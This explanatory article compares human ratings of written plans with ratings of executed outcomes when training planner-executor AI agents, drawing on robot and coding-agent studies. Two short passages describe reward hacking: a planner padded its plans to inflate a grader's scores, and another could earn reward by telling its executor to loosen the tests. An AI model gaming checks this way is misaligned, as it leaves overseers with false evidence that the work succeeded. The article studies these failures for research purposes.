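# Human ratings of plans versus ratings of executed outcomes in planner-executor agents

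## What raters can judge in a planner-executor agent

A planner-executor agent is an AI system that splits a task between two components. The planner, usually a large language model, writes a plan, a subgoal or an instruction, and the executor carries it out. The executor may be another model, a robot controller or a person. To improve the planner, developers often train it on human judgments, which they can collect at two points. A plan rating is a judgment of the written plan, made before anyone sees it carried out. An outcome rating is a judgment of what the executor achieved with the plan.

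Ratings of a plan and ratings of its outcome can disagree. Raters who read the plan have to guess how well the executor will carry it out. Seeing the result removes that guess, but the result also depends on the executor's skill and on chance, neither of which the planner controls.

### A robot and a coding agent

Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, tested a planner-executor agent on a two-armed tabletop robot at Google DeepMind, mostly in simulation. In one task, a lime, a banana, an orange and an apple lie on a table, and the instruction is to put the sourest fruit in the bowl. The planner is a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images. It has to infer from a picture of the table that the lime is the sourest fruit and write a command the robot can follow. The executor is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera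 images and a command into arm movements. In the standard setup, the executor works on one command for eight seconds, then the planner gets a new picture and writes the next command. This repeats for up to two minutes. A rater could judge each command as it appears, or wait to see which fruit ends up in the bowl.

The robot's success rate depends heavily on the executor. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the planner throughout, the robot completed 52.4 percent of long tasks (several movements in sequence) when a 3-billion-parameter executor drove the arms, and 41.3 percent with a 1-billion-parameter one. When the smaller executor was also trained on demonstrations from the same simulator, the figure fell to 7.5 percent. Each figure averages five tasks with 200 trials apiece. Hu and colleagues suspect that the extra training made the executor less flexible with language, so that a slight rewording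 of a command could throw it off. The retrained executor still succeeded 54.6 percent of the time on single-object tasks, so a rater who saw only those would greatly overestimate its ability on long tasks.

Software has the same split. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode in which the model can read a codebase but cannot edit any file until an engineer accepts its written plan. Anthropic's lesson for engineers, *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, includes a sample plan for a self-service panel that shows the status of a claim. The plan lists three files, the order of the work, an existing service's limit of 50 requests per second, and the tests that will show the change works. The planner and executor can be different models. Anthropic's *Model configuration* page describes a setting called opusplan, in which the Opus model writes the plan and the Sonnet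 model carries it out.

Many newer agents don't have a separate planner and executor. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from systems that connect a planner to other modules with hand-written logic toward single models that learn to plan and act through end-to-end training. SayCan, a Google kitchen robot whose plans and actions people rated separately, has the older design. Raters can still judge what a single-model agent achieves, but there may be no finished plan to read beforehand and no separate executor to hold fixed while the planner learns.

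### How ratings become a training signal

Humans cannot rate every plan that a planner writes during training. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a planner on 6,872 machine-learning research goals, sampling eight plans per goal on each pass, or about 55,000 plans. The experts who judged the finished planner had 45 minutes to compare each pair of plans. At that pace, comparing one pass's plans in pairs would take more than 20,000 hours of expert time.

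Developers avoid this problem with a reward model, which is trained on a limited number of ratings to predict what raters would say about new cases. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual three-step procedure. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect human preferences and train the reward model on them. Then they use the reward model to score text the language model generates, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring text more likely.

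The common form of reward model learns from pairs. For a task x and two plans p and p′, it produces scores r(x, p) and r(x, p′), and training fits those scores to the raters' choices through the formula

P(rater prefers p to p′) = σ(r(x, p) − r(x, p′))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Raters who judge plans supply such pairs directly. With outcome ratings, the rater compares two results and the developers credit each result to the plan behind it. The arithmetic of training is the same either way, which means it offers no protection if the ratings measure the wrong thing.

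Training can also lead to reward hacking, in which a model gains reward in a way that does not serve the reward's purpose. Goel and colleagues encountered a version of this in training that used no human ratings. A frozen copy of the original model graded each plan against a checklist drawn from a published paper. In early experiments the plans grew much longer, since a longer plan has more chances to satisfy a checklist item, and the researchers had to impose a 750-word limit. Even then, the grader's scores kept rising after about step 120, while those of a stronger outside grader, Claude 4 Sonnet, began to diverge. The later plans contained superfluous details that may have led the weaker grader to score them too highly. The researchers went back to the version from step 100.

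*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures this kind of divergence as the gap between the training grader's score and the score that a panel of three stronger models gives the same text. A panel can catch a grader that rewards padding. It is less useful for catching a wrong guess about the executor, because all the graders only read the plan, and the gap is zero if they all rate it highly and it then fails when executed.

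Rewards based on outcomes can also be hacked. A planner rewarded whenever the tests pass can earn more reward by telling the executor to loosen the tests.

### Plan value, luck and the imagined executor

Reinforcement learning already has a quantity that separates a choice from the luck of one run. It is the action-value function, which Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, define as the cumulative reward to expect from taking a given action in a given state and following a fixed policy afterward. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.) Treat the whole plan as the action and the executor as the policy that takes over, and the result is plan value:

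Q_E(x, p) = the average result of plan p on task x over many runs by executor E

If the result is either success or failure, plan value is a success rate. The subscript is easy to overlook, but a plan has a value only with a particular executor.

Luck is the difference between one run's result and the plan value. So, assuming the rater reads the result correctly,

outcome rating = Q_E(x, p) + luck

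By definition, luck averages out to zero over many runs. If a plan's success rate is Q, the average of n runs typically differs from Q by about √(Q(1 − Q)/n). For a plan that works 65 percent of the time, that is 48 percentage points after one run and 11 after twenty.

An agent's score on the same task can vary widely between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, includes an expense-reimbursement task on which the same model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Benchmark averages vary less. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a variation of 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between single runs, based on 60,000 attempts at a standard set of software issues. Those figures average over many tasks, whereas a rater may see only one run of one plan. Researchers who measure the variation use more runs than any rater would sit through. *On Randomness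 in Agentic Evals* (2026) uses ten runs on each of 500 tasks, and *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) uses 52 per pairing on a single task. Some of the variation in these studies comes from planning, because the agents could change their approach between runs. Fixing the plan would probably reduce the variation but not eliminate it.

A plan rating has no luck in it, because nothing has run. What it has is a guess. Writing I for the executor the rater imagines,

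plan rating = Q_I(x, p) + reading error

Reading error is whatever the wording adds or subtracts: a confident tone, a wealth of detail, a clumsy sentence in an otherwise good plan.

Some rating instructions specify who raters should imagine carrying out the plan. Goel and colleagues asked 25 experts how useful each plan would be "if assigned to an average ML graduate student to carry out". Anthropic tells engineers to keep revising a plan until an engineer who never saw the conversation could implement it from the text alone. That is a sensible test of whether the plan is clear to a human engineer, but a model will carry it out.

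Goel and colleagues also asked the experts which plan would lead to better research results "if implemented to the word", which amounts to assuming an executor that makes no mistakes. The experts picked the trained planner's plans over the original model's 73.4 percent of the time. Yet they found the trained planner's plans clearer to execute in only 43.7 percent of comparisons, and more feasible in only 36.4 percent. When a plan promises better results but is harder to carry out, its value depends especially on who executes it. Nobody ran these plans, so it is unknown which of the experts' judgments would have held up if a real graduate student had carried them out.

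Raters could guess better if they knew the executor better. Hu and colleagues had a model condense ten earlier episodes of a task into brief notes on what the executor could do, and gave them to the planner. Success on long tasks rose from 52.4 to 60.0 percent. A plan rater could read the same notes, but it is an open question whether a human would benefit as much.

### Two plans and two executors

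Suppose a planner has written two plans for one task, with these success rates:

| | Executor the raters imagine | Real executor |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 90% | 40% |
| Plan B | 70% | 65% |

Plan A might rely on a few ambitious commands that a capable executor would handle easily, while plan B takes smaller steps. Plan raters choose A, which would be the right choice if the executor were as capable as they imagine. With the real executor, A succeeds 25 percentage points less often than B.

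Outcome raters see the real executor, but they learn little from a single run of each plan. B alone succeeds 39 percent of the time (0.65 × 0.60). A alone succeeds 14 percent of the time (0.40 × 0.35), and raters then pick the worse plan. In the other 47 percent of cases, both plans succeed or both fail, so raters learn nothing about which is better. With twenty runs of each plan, B has more successes about 93 percent of the time, and raters pick B about 95 percent of the time if a coin toss settles ties.

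Noisy outcome ratings can train a sound reward model if there are enough of them, but collecting more plan ratings does little to correct their errors. If a thousand plan raters all imagine the same overly capable executor, they will all choose A, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn to favor plans like A. Averaging would correct this only if their guesses scattered evenly around the real executor. Luck in outcome ratings does average out, and it can do so across a training set, without twenty runs of every plan. Over thousands of single-run pairs, the decisive ones favor B by 39 to 14. Under the logistic formula, a reward model fitted to those pairs would score B higher by ln(39/14), or about 1.02, which is exactly the difference in log-odds between a 65 percent and a 40 percent success rate.

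If the stronger executor that the plan raters had in mind replaces the real one, A succeeds 90 percent of the time and B 70 percent. The correct ranking reverses, so the plan raters' unchanged judgment is now right. The 40 recorded runs are still accurate for the old executor, but B, now the worse plan, did better in them by what looks like a solid margin.

Swaps like this are routine. When a user picks opusplan on Anthropic's own API, Opus 5.5 plans and Sonnet 5.5 executes. On Amazon Bedrock, according to Anthropic's list of defaults, the same setting pairs the same planner with the older Sonnet 4.5. Researchers who train planners often avoid the problem by freezing the executor, so that Q_E doesn't change while the planner learns. *Training High-Level Schedulers with Execution-Feedback Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon GUI Automation* (2025), a paper on agents that operate graphical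 interfaces, calls its executor "a frozen, swappable component". Freezing the executor keeps the outcome ratings consistent with one another, but swapping it later can make them out of date. Lambert points to a related difference between value functions, whose training targets change as the policy changes, and outcome reward models, which learn from fixed labels. A reward model fitted once to outcome ratings will therefore keep scoring plans for an executor that the developers may have replaced.

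Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* that a very capable executor, even if nobody swaps it, can complete a task despite a poor plan, which then earns the planner a high reward. In their tests on three sets of text-based tasks, GPT-5 averaged 88.1 out of 100 with their planner's help, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B averaged 59.4. But GPT-5 scored 84.5 with no plan, so its uplift, the score with a plan minus the score without one, was only 3.6 points. Capable executors also narrow the difference between plans' success rates. If two plans succeed 95 and 93 percent of the time, telling them apart as reliably as A and B takes roughly 760 runs of each instead of 20.

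### What each rating costs

Plan ratings are appealing mainly because they need no executions. Comparing A and B by outcome takes 40 runs, which would take up to 80 minutes on the Google DeepMind robot, with its two-minute limit per trial. A simulator can run trials in parallel, which is how Hu and colleagues could run 200 per task. On a physical robot, they ran only five trials per system.

Whether plans or outcomes take longer to rate depends on the task. An expert needs a long time to judge a research plan, as the 45-minute comparisons show, but checking whether a lime is in a bowl takes a second. In software, running the tests named in the plan can replace part of the outcome rater's work. But someone rating the results of a research project has to wait for the project to finish and then read the results. Training a planner on those outcomes also has to wait until the project is finished.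 Goel and colleagues trained on graded plans because of this delay and expense, and they saw no practical alternative in medicine, where they consider accurate simulators infeasible.

In practical terms, rating plans and rating outcomes differ most in risk. A plan rater can reject a harmful plan before it runs. In Claude Code's plan mode, an engineer who rejects a plan loses only some reading time, because at that stage, as Anthropic puts it, "changing course is still a matter of editing a document". An outcome rater judges after the files have changed or the robot arm has moved. The danger is greatest early in training, when the planner is worst, and Goel and colleagues cite it as an ethical objection to learning by trial and error in the real world. However, plan raters catch only the harm they can see in the text, so an executor can still do damage while carrying out a plan that looked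 harmless.

Four questions help in reading any experiment with such ratings. Which executor carried out the plans, and will the same one do the work later? Did raters see the plan alone, some account of the executor, a recording of the run, or only its result? How many times was each plan run, given how little a single run of each of two plans can show about which is better? Did the study train a planner on the ratings or only compare scores? This last question matters because two sets of ratings can differ yet have much the same effect when used to train a planner, while a small consistent error that is barely visible in a comparison can grow large during training.

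## Kitchen robots whose plans and actions were rated separately

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a robot system built by Google and the robot maker Everyday Robots. It handles everyday requests in an office kitchen, such as bringing a sponge after someone spills a drink. Its planner was PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, and its executor controlled a mobile robot with one arm and a two-fingered gripper. Both are long out of date, but the experiment is still useful because people rated the robot's plans and its actions separately, on the same 101 instructions.

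### How SayCan picks a skill

PaLM chose from a list of short skills instead of writing free-form plans. Each skill had a text label, such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the apple". Ahn and colleagues drew up 551 skills and used the ones that the robot performed well and that combined easily into longer tasks.

For each skill, the system computed two probabilities. PaLM supplied the probability that the skill was the right next step for the instruction. A value function, trained with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, supplied the probability that the robot would complete the skill from its current situation. The robot then ran the skill with the highest product:

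score = P(skill is the right next step) × P(robot completes the skill)

Suppose someone has spilled a drink and there is no sponge in view. To use made-up numbers, PaLM might give "pick up the sponge" 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3. The value function gives them 0.1 and 0.9, because the robot cannot grasp a sponge it has not found. The products are 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for one. The system then adds "find a sponge" to PaLM's prompt and scores every skill again, repeating this until "done" gets the highest score.

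The product estimates the chance that a skill moves the task forward, assuming that a failed skill contributes nothing. This is close to plan value, but it covers only one step at a time, so a step can score well and still lead into a sequence that the robot usually fails to finish. The system also added each skill to the prompt whether or not the robot had completed it, so PaLM could continue the plan as if the robot still held a sponge it had dropped.

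Another weakness of SayCan's success estimates was that they described a different controller from the one that moved the arm, so they too relied on an imagined executor. The arm's controller had learned by copying demonstrations, which gave the higher success rates. The value function behind the estimates came from a controller that Ahn and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator.

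### Two ratings for 101 instructions

Three people rated each plan by judging whether the skills SayCan had chosen could achieve the instruction, even if the robot failed to perform them. Three people rated each execution by watching the robot and judging "whether the robot achieves the task specified by the task string". A plan or execution counted as a success if at least two of the three said yes.

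Majority voting among three raters removes much of the individual error. If each rater is independently wrong one time in ten, the majority is wrong less than 3 percent of the time. Voting does not remove mistakes that all three share. The plan question is also lenient, because raters judge whether a plan can work, not how often it does. A plan that succeeds 40 percent of the time passes, as does one that succeeds 65 percent of the time.

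Ahn and colleagues tested the robot in a mock kitchen, where it had learned its skills, and in the real office kitchen that the mock one copied. These are the success rates, in percent:

| Instructions | Mock kitchen, plan | Mock kitchen, execution | Real kitchen, plan | Real kitchen, execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill ("Let go of the coke can") | 100 | 100 | 93 | 87 |
| Abstract nouns ("Bring me a fruit") | 67 | 47 | 60 | 40 |
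| Abstract verbs ("Restock the rice chips on the far counter") | 100 | 93 | 93 | 73 |
| Structured ("Move the rice chips to the far counter") | 93 | 87 | 93 | 47 |
| Task already partly done | 64 | 55 | 64 | 55 |
| Crowd-sourced wording | 87 | 87 | 73 | 60 |
| Long tasks | 73 | 47 | 73 | 47 |
| All 101 | 84 | 74 | 81 | 60 |

Moving to the real kitchen lowered plan success by 3 points and execution success by 14. A developer who collected only plan ratings would have concluded that the move made almost no difference.

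The gap between plan and execution ratings is widest for structured instructions in the real kitchen, where raters approved 93 percent of plans and 47 percent of executions. Each family has only 11 or 15 instructions, though, and the percentages are consistent with one run per instruction, with raters approving 14 of the 15 structured plans and 7 of the 15 executions. The abstract-verb family asks for the same kinds of task in looser language, and raters approved 14 of its plans and 11 of its executions. If the robot were equally good at both families, chance alone would produce a difference of four or more approved executions about one time in five. The 46-point gap is therefore probably exaggerated. The overall gap of 21 points, from 101 instructions, is much less likely to be due to chance.

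The gap was widest for a skill that Ahn and colleagues added later, opening and closing drawers. They tested it on 21 requests, such as restocking the drawer with Coke and Pepsi. Raters approved every plan, but only 33 percent of the executions succeeded. Ahn and colleagues attribute the failures to the chain of arm movements. With one arm, the robot had to take a bag of chips out of the drawer, set it on the counter, close the drawer and then pick the bag up again. Even when the written plan looks correct, each added step makes failure more likely. For example, if five steps each work 80 percent of the time, all five succeed only 33 percent of the time.

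Plan raters catch some feasibility problems. When Ahn and colleagues removed the value function and used PaLM alone, plan success in the mock kitchen fell from 84 to 67 percent. It fell most for tasks that were already partly done, from 64 to 18 percent. PaLM received no images, so without the value function its plans couldn't take into account whether the robot was already holding a can. A rater who knows the starting situation can see that such a plan doesn't fit it, even without knowing anything about the robot's grip. Ahn and colleagues reported only plan ratings for this version, so it is unknown how much the value function improved the robot's actual results.

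Later household planners kept a similar check. *InteLiPlan* (Ly, Lu and Havoutis, 2024), for example, gives its language model a yes-or-no signal for whether the robot can reach an object without a collision. The signal shows whether a movement is possible, but like the SayCan raters' question, it doesn't measure how often the movement works.

### What each column would teach a planner

Nobody trained PaLM on either set of ratings, though Ahn and colleagues did use human ratings to reward the executor's individual skills. Three people watched a video of each attempt, and it counted as a success if two of them said it was. We can still work out roughly what a planner would learn from either of the two sets.

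On the drawer requests, every plan scored the same, so the planner would learn nothing from plan ratings and would keep writing plans that fail two times in three. Plan ratings would be more useful on long tasks, where most failures happened because PaLM ended the plan early, for instance after fetching one of two objects. Raters can spot that mistake by reading the plan, without running it on a robot.

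Execution ratings would penalize many plans that the raters had approved. In the real kitchen, 40 percent of the runs failed. If no rejected plan led to a success, raters had approved the plan in 21 of every 40 failures. For the drawer requests, they had approved the plan in every failure. Whether these penalties are misplaced depends on what other plans are available. If another order of steps needs fewer grasps, a low execution score pushes the planner toward that order, which a plan rating of "valid" cannot do. If every workable plan relies on the same weak skill, the differences in reward between plans come only from luck, and the planner can't learn from them until someone improves the skill.

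Plan and execution ratings agree more closely when they are used to choose between two planners. Ahn and colleagues also ran SayCan in the mock kitchen with FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter language model, in place of PaLM. Plan success fell from 84 to 70 percent, and execution success fell from 74 to 61 percent. With either planner, the robot completed about seven tasks for every eight approved plans, so plan ratings alone would have picked the better planner. Plan ratings are less dependable when the differences are small. On abstract nouns, PaLM had the better plans (67 percent to 60) and FLAN had the better executions (53 percent to 47), but each difference was a single instruction.

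### Scoring every command

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) scored each command separately, whereas SayCan's raters gave one verdict on a whole plan. The system, from the company Physical Intelligence and two universities, clears tables, makes sandwiches and picks groceries off a shelf. Its planner, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, issues a new command every second and whenever the user speaks. The executor is π0, a vision-language-action model.

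A human evaluator who did not know which system was running scored 20 trials per task for each system. Instruction accuracy is the share of the planner's commands that fit both the user's request and what the cameras show. Task progress is the share of objects that end up in the right place or arrangement. Hi Robot's instruction accuracy averaged more than 40 percent higher than that of GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model paired with the same executor. Hi Robot also made more task progress in all three settings. GPT-4o often lost track of what was happening once the robot began to move. For example, it told the robot to "pick up bermuda triangle" and to grasp new objects while the gripper was full.

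Instruction accuracy resembles a plan rating in that a command can count as correct even if the robot carries it out badly. It is also an average, which can hide serious mistakes. At one command per second, a two-minute trial contains about 120 commands. If one of them has the robot put pickles in a sandwich for someone who is allergic to them, instruction accuracy falls by less than a percentage point. Task progress could also stay high despite the mistake, since most of the ingredients would be in the right place.

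Systems without a planner produced no commands to score, so the evaluator inferred what the robot was trying to do from its movements. Instruction accuracy for these systems is therefore partly an outcome rating, because a clumsy reach for the right object can look like a reach for the wrong one.

Hi Robot's planner learned from recordings, not from these scores. Shi and colleagues recorded people operating the robots by remote control, cut the recordings into skills of one to three seconds, and labeled them. Another model then generated user requests that could have led to each skill. This kept the planner close to commands that the robots had physically performed, and the executor learned from the same recordings. However, the planner received no information about how often the executor succeeded at each command. Shi and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest making the planner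 better account for how well the executor completes its commands.

### Swapping planners and executors

When a run fails, the result alone does not show whether the planner or the executor was at fault. To separate the two, Shi and colleagues replaced Hi Robot's planner with a human expert, who typed the commands that seemed most likely to succeed. The executor then performed almost flawlessly, so most of Hi Robot's remaining failures can be attributed to the planner, although part of the expert's advantage may have come from knowing which commands suited the robot. SayCan had the opposite problem on drawer requests, where its plans were good but its executor was weak.

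Hu and colleagues also varied the planner for their tabletop robot, which had done far better on long tasks with a larger executor. They compared three sizes of Gemini 2.5, all allowed to reason before answering. On long tasks, the robot succeeded 58.2 percent of the time with the smallest model, Flash-Lite, 52.4 percent with Flash and 53.1 percent with Pro, the largest. Flash-Lite's lead may be a misprint, because the paper elsewhere gives the same figure for the standard setup, which uses Flash. Pro showed no clear advantage. Reasoning mattered more than size. Without it, success fell by about 5 points with Flash and 9 with Flash-Lite.

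Hu and colleagues found the same pattern with other models and another simulator. Success rates were 76.0, 70.7 and 73.3 percent with planners of 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Retraining the executor on a single instruction, which made it less responsive to other wording, cut success from 73.3 to 32.0 percent. Someone rating only the plans could have found the commands equally good before and after the retraining.

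How much a planner contributes also depends on the task. On short tasks in the original simulator, a basic planner made no difference: the executor succeeded 69.6 percent of the time with or without it. On long tasks, the executor succeeded 25.3 percent of the time alone, 40.6 percent with the basic planner and 67.1 percent with the best setup. Ratings of plans for short tasks would therefore have been little help in judging the basic planner's value.

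Planners are poor at predicting how the executor will perform. In one version of the system, the planner had to state how long each command would take, and the executor worked for that long before the planner issued the next one. The success rate on long tasks was 43.5 percent, compared with 52.4 percent when every command got eight seconds. Hu and colleagues think the executor's behavior varies too much from run to run for its timing to be predictable. People rating plans would face the same difficulty, probably with less information about the executor.

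Checking the result of each command worked better. A success detector, another model that judged whether the robot had completed the command, raised success on long tasks to 57.4 percent. The detector received information directly from the simulator that few real robots could provide. Corrupting 10 percent of its judgments did no harm. At higher error rates, false reports of success did the most damage, because the planner moved on with a step still undone. SayCan also moved on to the next step when a skill failed.

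The planner's wording would matter even with a better executor. Hu and colleagues built a scripted executor that carried out commands almost perfectly, but only if it recognized particular verbs and nouns, so it would ignore many commands that a human reader would understand. With the full planning setup, it completed about 95 percent of a set of difficult long tasks. Removing parts of the setup, such as the text description of the scene, could reduce that to nearly zero.

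### Executors in late 2026

Google DeepMind's current robots still have a separate planner and executor. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that breaks down tasks lasting several minutes, tracks their progress and can correct course when a step fails. One of the company's new safety tests measures whether the planner can predict if a task is possible and ask for human help when unsure. In SayCan, the value function made that kind of prediction.

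In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a new executor, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls the company's most capable vision-language-action model. Its reliability varies greatly between tasks. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the company's results from more than 200 tasks. Compared with an earlier model, success rose from 0 to 93 percent at closing a toolbox lid, from 29 to 75 percent at taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and from 0 to 52 percent at brushing trash into a dustpan. If the steps failed independently, a plan that needed all three would succeed about 36 percent of the time. Despite the large gains in each skill, that is little better than SayCan's drawer requests.

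The executor does much better on a narrow, repetitive job. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. It succeeded 96 percent of the time. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Gemini Robotics ER tracked the workflow while the new executor moved the arms and hands, so the 96 percent measures their combined performance. Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, and we cannot tell from this figure how many failures began with the planner.

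## People choosing between plans and then following them

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025), 126 people used an interface called Planorama to choose between two model-written plans for answering a question and then follow one of them. Their choices poorly predicted which plan helped people more. This was so even though judging a plan ought to be easier for people who will carry it out themselves than for people rating a robot's plan, who have to guess what an unfamiliar machine can do.

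### The Planorama experiment

Half of the 300 questions were math problems and half were trivia, and each took several steps to answer. To say where the first tsar was born, for instance, you first have to find out that he was Ivan IV. Balepur and colleagues picked questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly without a plan, and rewrote the ones that were ambiguous. Four planner models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Qwen-2 72B and Llama-3 405B) each wrote pairs of plans for about a quarter of the questions. The researchers prompted them to make the two plans different, keep both brief and not give away any answers.

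Users read the question and both plans, then picked the plan they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately, or called it a tie. Planorama gave them one of the two plans at random, regardless of their choice, and showed its steps one at a time. They had three minutes to answer, with a calculator for math questions and web search for trivia. The software recorded whether their first answer was correct and how long they took. Users made 5,584 comparisons, which are the plan ratings, and carried out plans 4,388 times. No one rated the outcomes, because the software checked each answer against a key.

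If users had followed the plans they picked, it would have been hard to separate the effect of the plan from the ability of the user. Quick, confident users might favor terse plans, which would then look good because strong problem-solvers had followed them. Random assignment prevents this, and it also shows how people do with plans they rejected. Records of ordinary use can't show that, because when an engineer accepts one of two plans from a coding agent, nobody finds out how the other would have gone.

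Nobody could follow both plans for a question, because they would know the answer after the first. A different group of people therefore tested each plan. The totals work out to about seven runs per plan, though the paper's summary gives eight or nine. In groups that small, the better problem-solvers can easily end up with the same plan by chance.

### Separating the plan from the person

Item response theory corrects for this. Test designers use it to compare exam questions that different students have answered. Balepur and colleagues treated each combination of a question and a plan as an exam item, and modeled the chance of a correct answer as

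P(user j answers correctly with plan i) = σ(γᵢ(θⱼ − βᵢ))

where σ is the same logistic function that reward models use. θⱼ is the user's skill, and βᵢ is the difficulty of the question when the user has that plan. γᵢ, the plan's discrimination, sets how sharply success rises with skill. The model estimates all of these together from everyone's answers. Since both plans in a pair go with the same question, the one with the lower β is the more helpful.

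Suppose two plans for one question both have γ = 1, but plan C has a difficulty of 1 and plan D a difficulty of 0. These are the chances of a correct answer:

| | Skilled user (θ = 2) | Less skilled user (θ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan C (β = 1) | 73% | 27% |
| Plan D (β = 0) | 88% | 50% |

Plan D is better for everyone. Suppose eight people follow each plan, and by chance six of plan C's users are skilled but only two of plan D's. The expected success rates are then 62 percent for C and 60 percent for D, so the worse plan looks slightly better on raw averages. Item response theory can avoid this mistake because it estimates each person's skill from all the questions that person answered, about 35 on average.

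The full model also uses speed, but only for correct answers, because a slow failure might mean either that the plan was confusing or that the user was determined. It predicts that people will finish sooner the more their skill exceeds the difficulty.

The correction puts everyone on a single scale of skill, so it cannot represent two equally skilled people who need different kinds of help. If two plans differ in γ, one can be better for strong users and the other for weak ones, and comparing β alone would not show this. The math plans with the highest γ tended to be longer, and the trivia plans with the highest γ had unusual steps, such as identifying a song from its release date. The most important limit is that a skill estimate for people gives no information about other kinds of executor. Balepur and colleagues fitted a separate model to an AI agent's results.

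### Which signals picked the helpful plan

That agent was GPT-4o, which worked through every plan with a calculator or a search tool, as the users had. GPT-4o also acted as a judge, reading both plans and predicting which would help a person more. Six reward models that had scored highly on a standard benchmark also rated the plans. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each signal favored the plan that did better in practice, for users and for the agent. Random guessing would favor the better plan in 50% of pairs.

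| Signal | Helped users, math | Helped users, trivia | Helped agent, math | Helped agent, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' majority choice | 52 | 56 | 55 | 49 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 59 | 56 | 53 | 54 |
| Six reward models | 51–60 | 51–53 | 39–43 | 35–43 |
| GPT-4o agent's own results | 57 | 63 | – | – |

Across both kinds of question, the plan that most users chose was the one that helped users more in 54 percent of the 300 pairs. Guessing would do that well about one time in ten. The plan that worked better for the agent was the one that helped users more in 60 percent of pairs, which is very unlikely to be chance. A single agent's runs were therefore at least as good a guide to what helps people as the users' majority vote.

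Users may have had some sense of which plan was quicker. When Balepur and colleagues defined the helpful plan by completion time alone, users chose it in 61 percent of math pairs and 56 percent of trivia pairs, compared with 50 and 53 percent when it was defined by accuracy alone.

Luck in the results lowers all of these numbers. If two plans succeed 80 and 70 percent of the time and each is run eight times, the better plan gets the better results only about 67 percent of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. A rater who always picked the better plan would therefore score only 67 percent. If every pair were like this one, users' 54 percent would mean that they had picked the better plan about 61 percent of the time, and the agent's 60 percent would mean about 79. The real correction is unknown because it depends on how far apart the plans were and how much the completion times help.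 Balepur and colleagues call all these signals near random, which probably understates the agent's accuracy.

Users were randomly assigned a plan, so some got the one they had picked and others got the one they had rejected. The two groups did about equally well in accuracy and speed, which suggests that individual users did not know which plan suited them. Learning each user's taste in plans would therefore not have made the choices much more useful.

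Most users could still recognize a clearly bad plan. Only seven failed the attention checks, in which one of the two plans was clearly wrong. The differences in the real pairs were subtle because one model had written both plans and the researchers had checked them by hand. Reinforcement learning often depends on such subtle differences, because a planner that samples several plans for one task and learns which to favor is usually comparing plans of similar quality.

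Each of the six reward models usually gave the higher score to the plan that helped the agent less, and one did so in 65 percent of trivia pairs. A developer using that model to choose plans for the agent would do better to pick the plan it scored lower. The six models also agreed with one another in 73 to 91 percent of pairs, so a developer who checked one against another would have been falsely reassured.

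### What makes a plan look good

To find out what the raters were responding to, Balepur and colleagues measured five surface features of each plan: the number of steps, the words per step, the overlap with the question's wording, the variety of vocabulary and a readability score. They then tried to predict preference and helpfulness from the differences between the plans in each pair. Adjusted R² is the share of the variation that the features explain, with a penalty for using many features, which can push it slightly below zero:

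| Adjusted R² | Math | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preference | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Models' preference | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Helpfulness to users | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| Helpfulness to the agent | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Five crude features explain more than half of the variation in which plans models preferred on trivia, but almost none of the variation in which plans worked. Some of this difference is due to luck, because no feature can predict the random part of a result. Still, the features explain so much of the models' preferences that a planner trained on those preferences could raise its reward substantially just by changing its style.

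Users preferred plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step. Preferring fewer steps was reasonable on trivia, where such plans helped both people and the agent. Models preferred trivia plans with more steps, which may be one reason the reward models did so badly for the agent. Users (on trivia) and models also preferred plans that repeated the question's wording, though this repetition had no clear link to success.

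People also prefer brief plans when more is at stake. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), people chose between plans for an agent that had to repair harm it had caused. They favored fast, focused plans over comprehensive ones, and a plan's likelihood of success had no detectable effect on their choices. Speed matters in an emergency, so this preference isn't necessarily a mistake, but training a planner on these choices would do little to make it write plans that work.

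In 129 of Planorama's 300 pairs, most users preferred the less helpful plan. Several of these cases would have been hard to foresee. One trivia question required finding the country of origin of the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a New Zealand cricket team. Users preferred the plan that looked this up in one search, but when one user followed it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page called "Super Smash". Everyone who followed the other plan, which used two searches, got the answer right. Raters could have foreseen this only if they knew how the search tool behaved.

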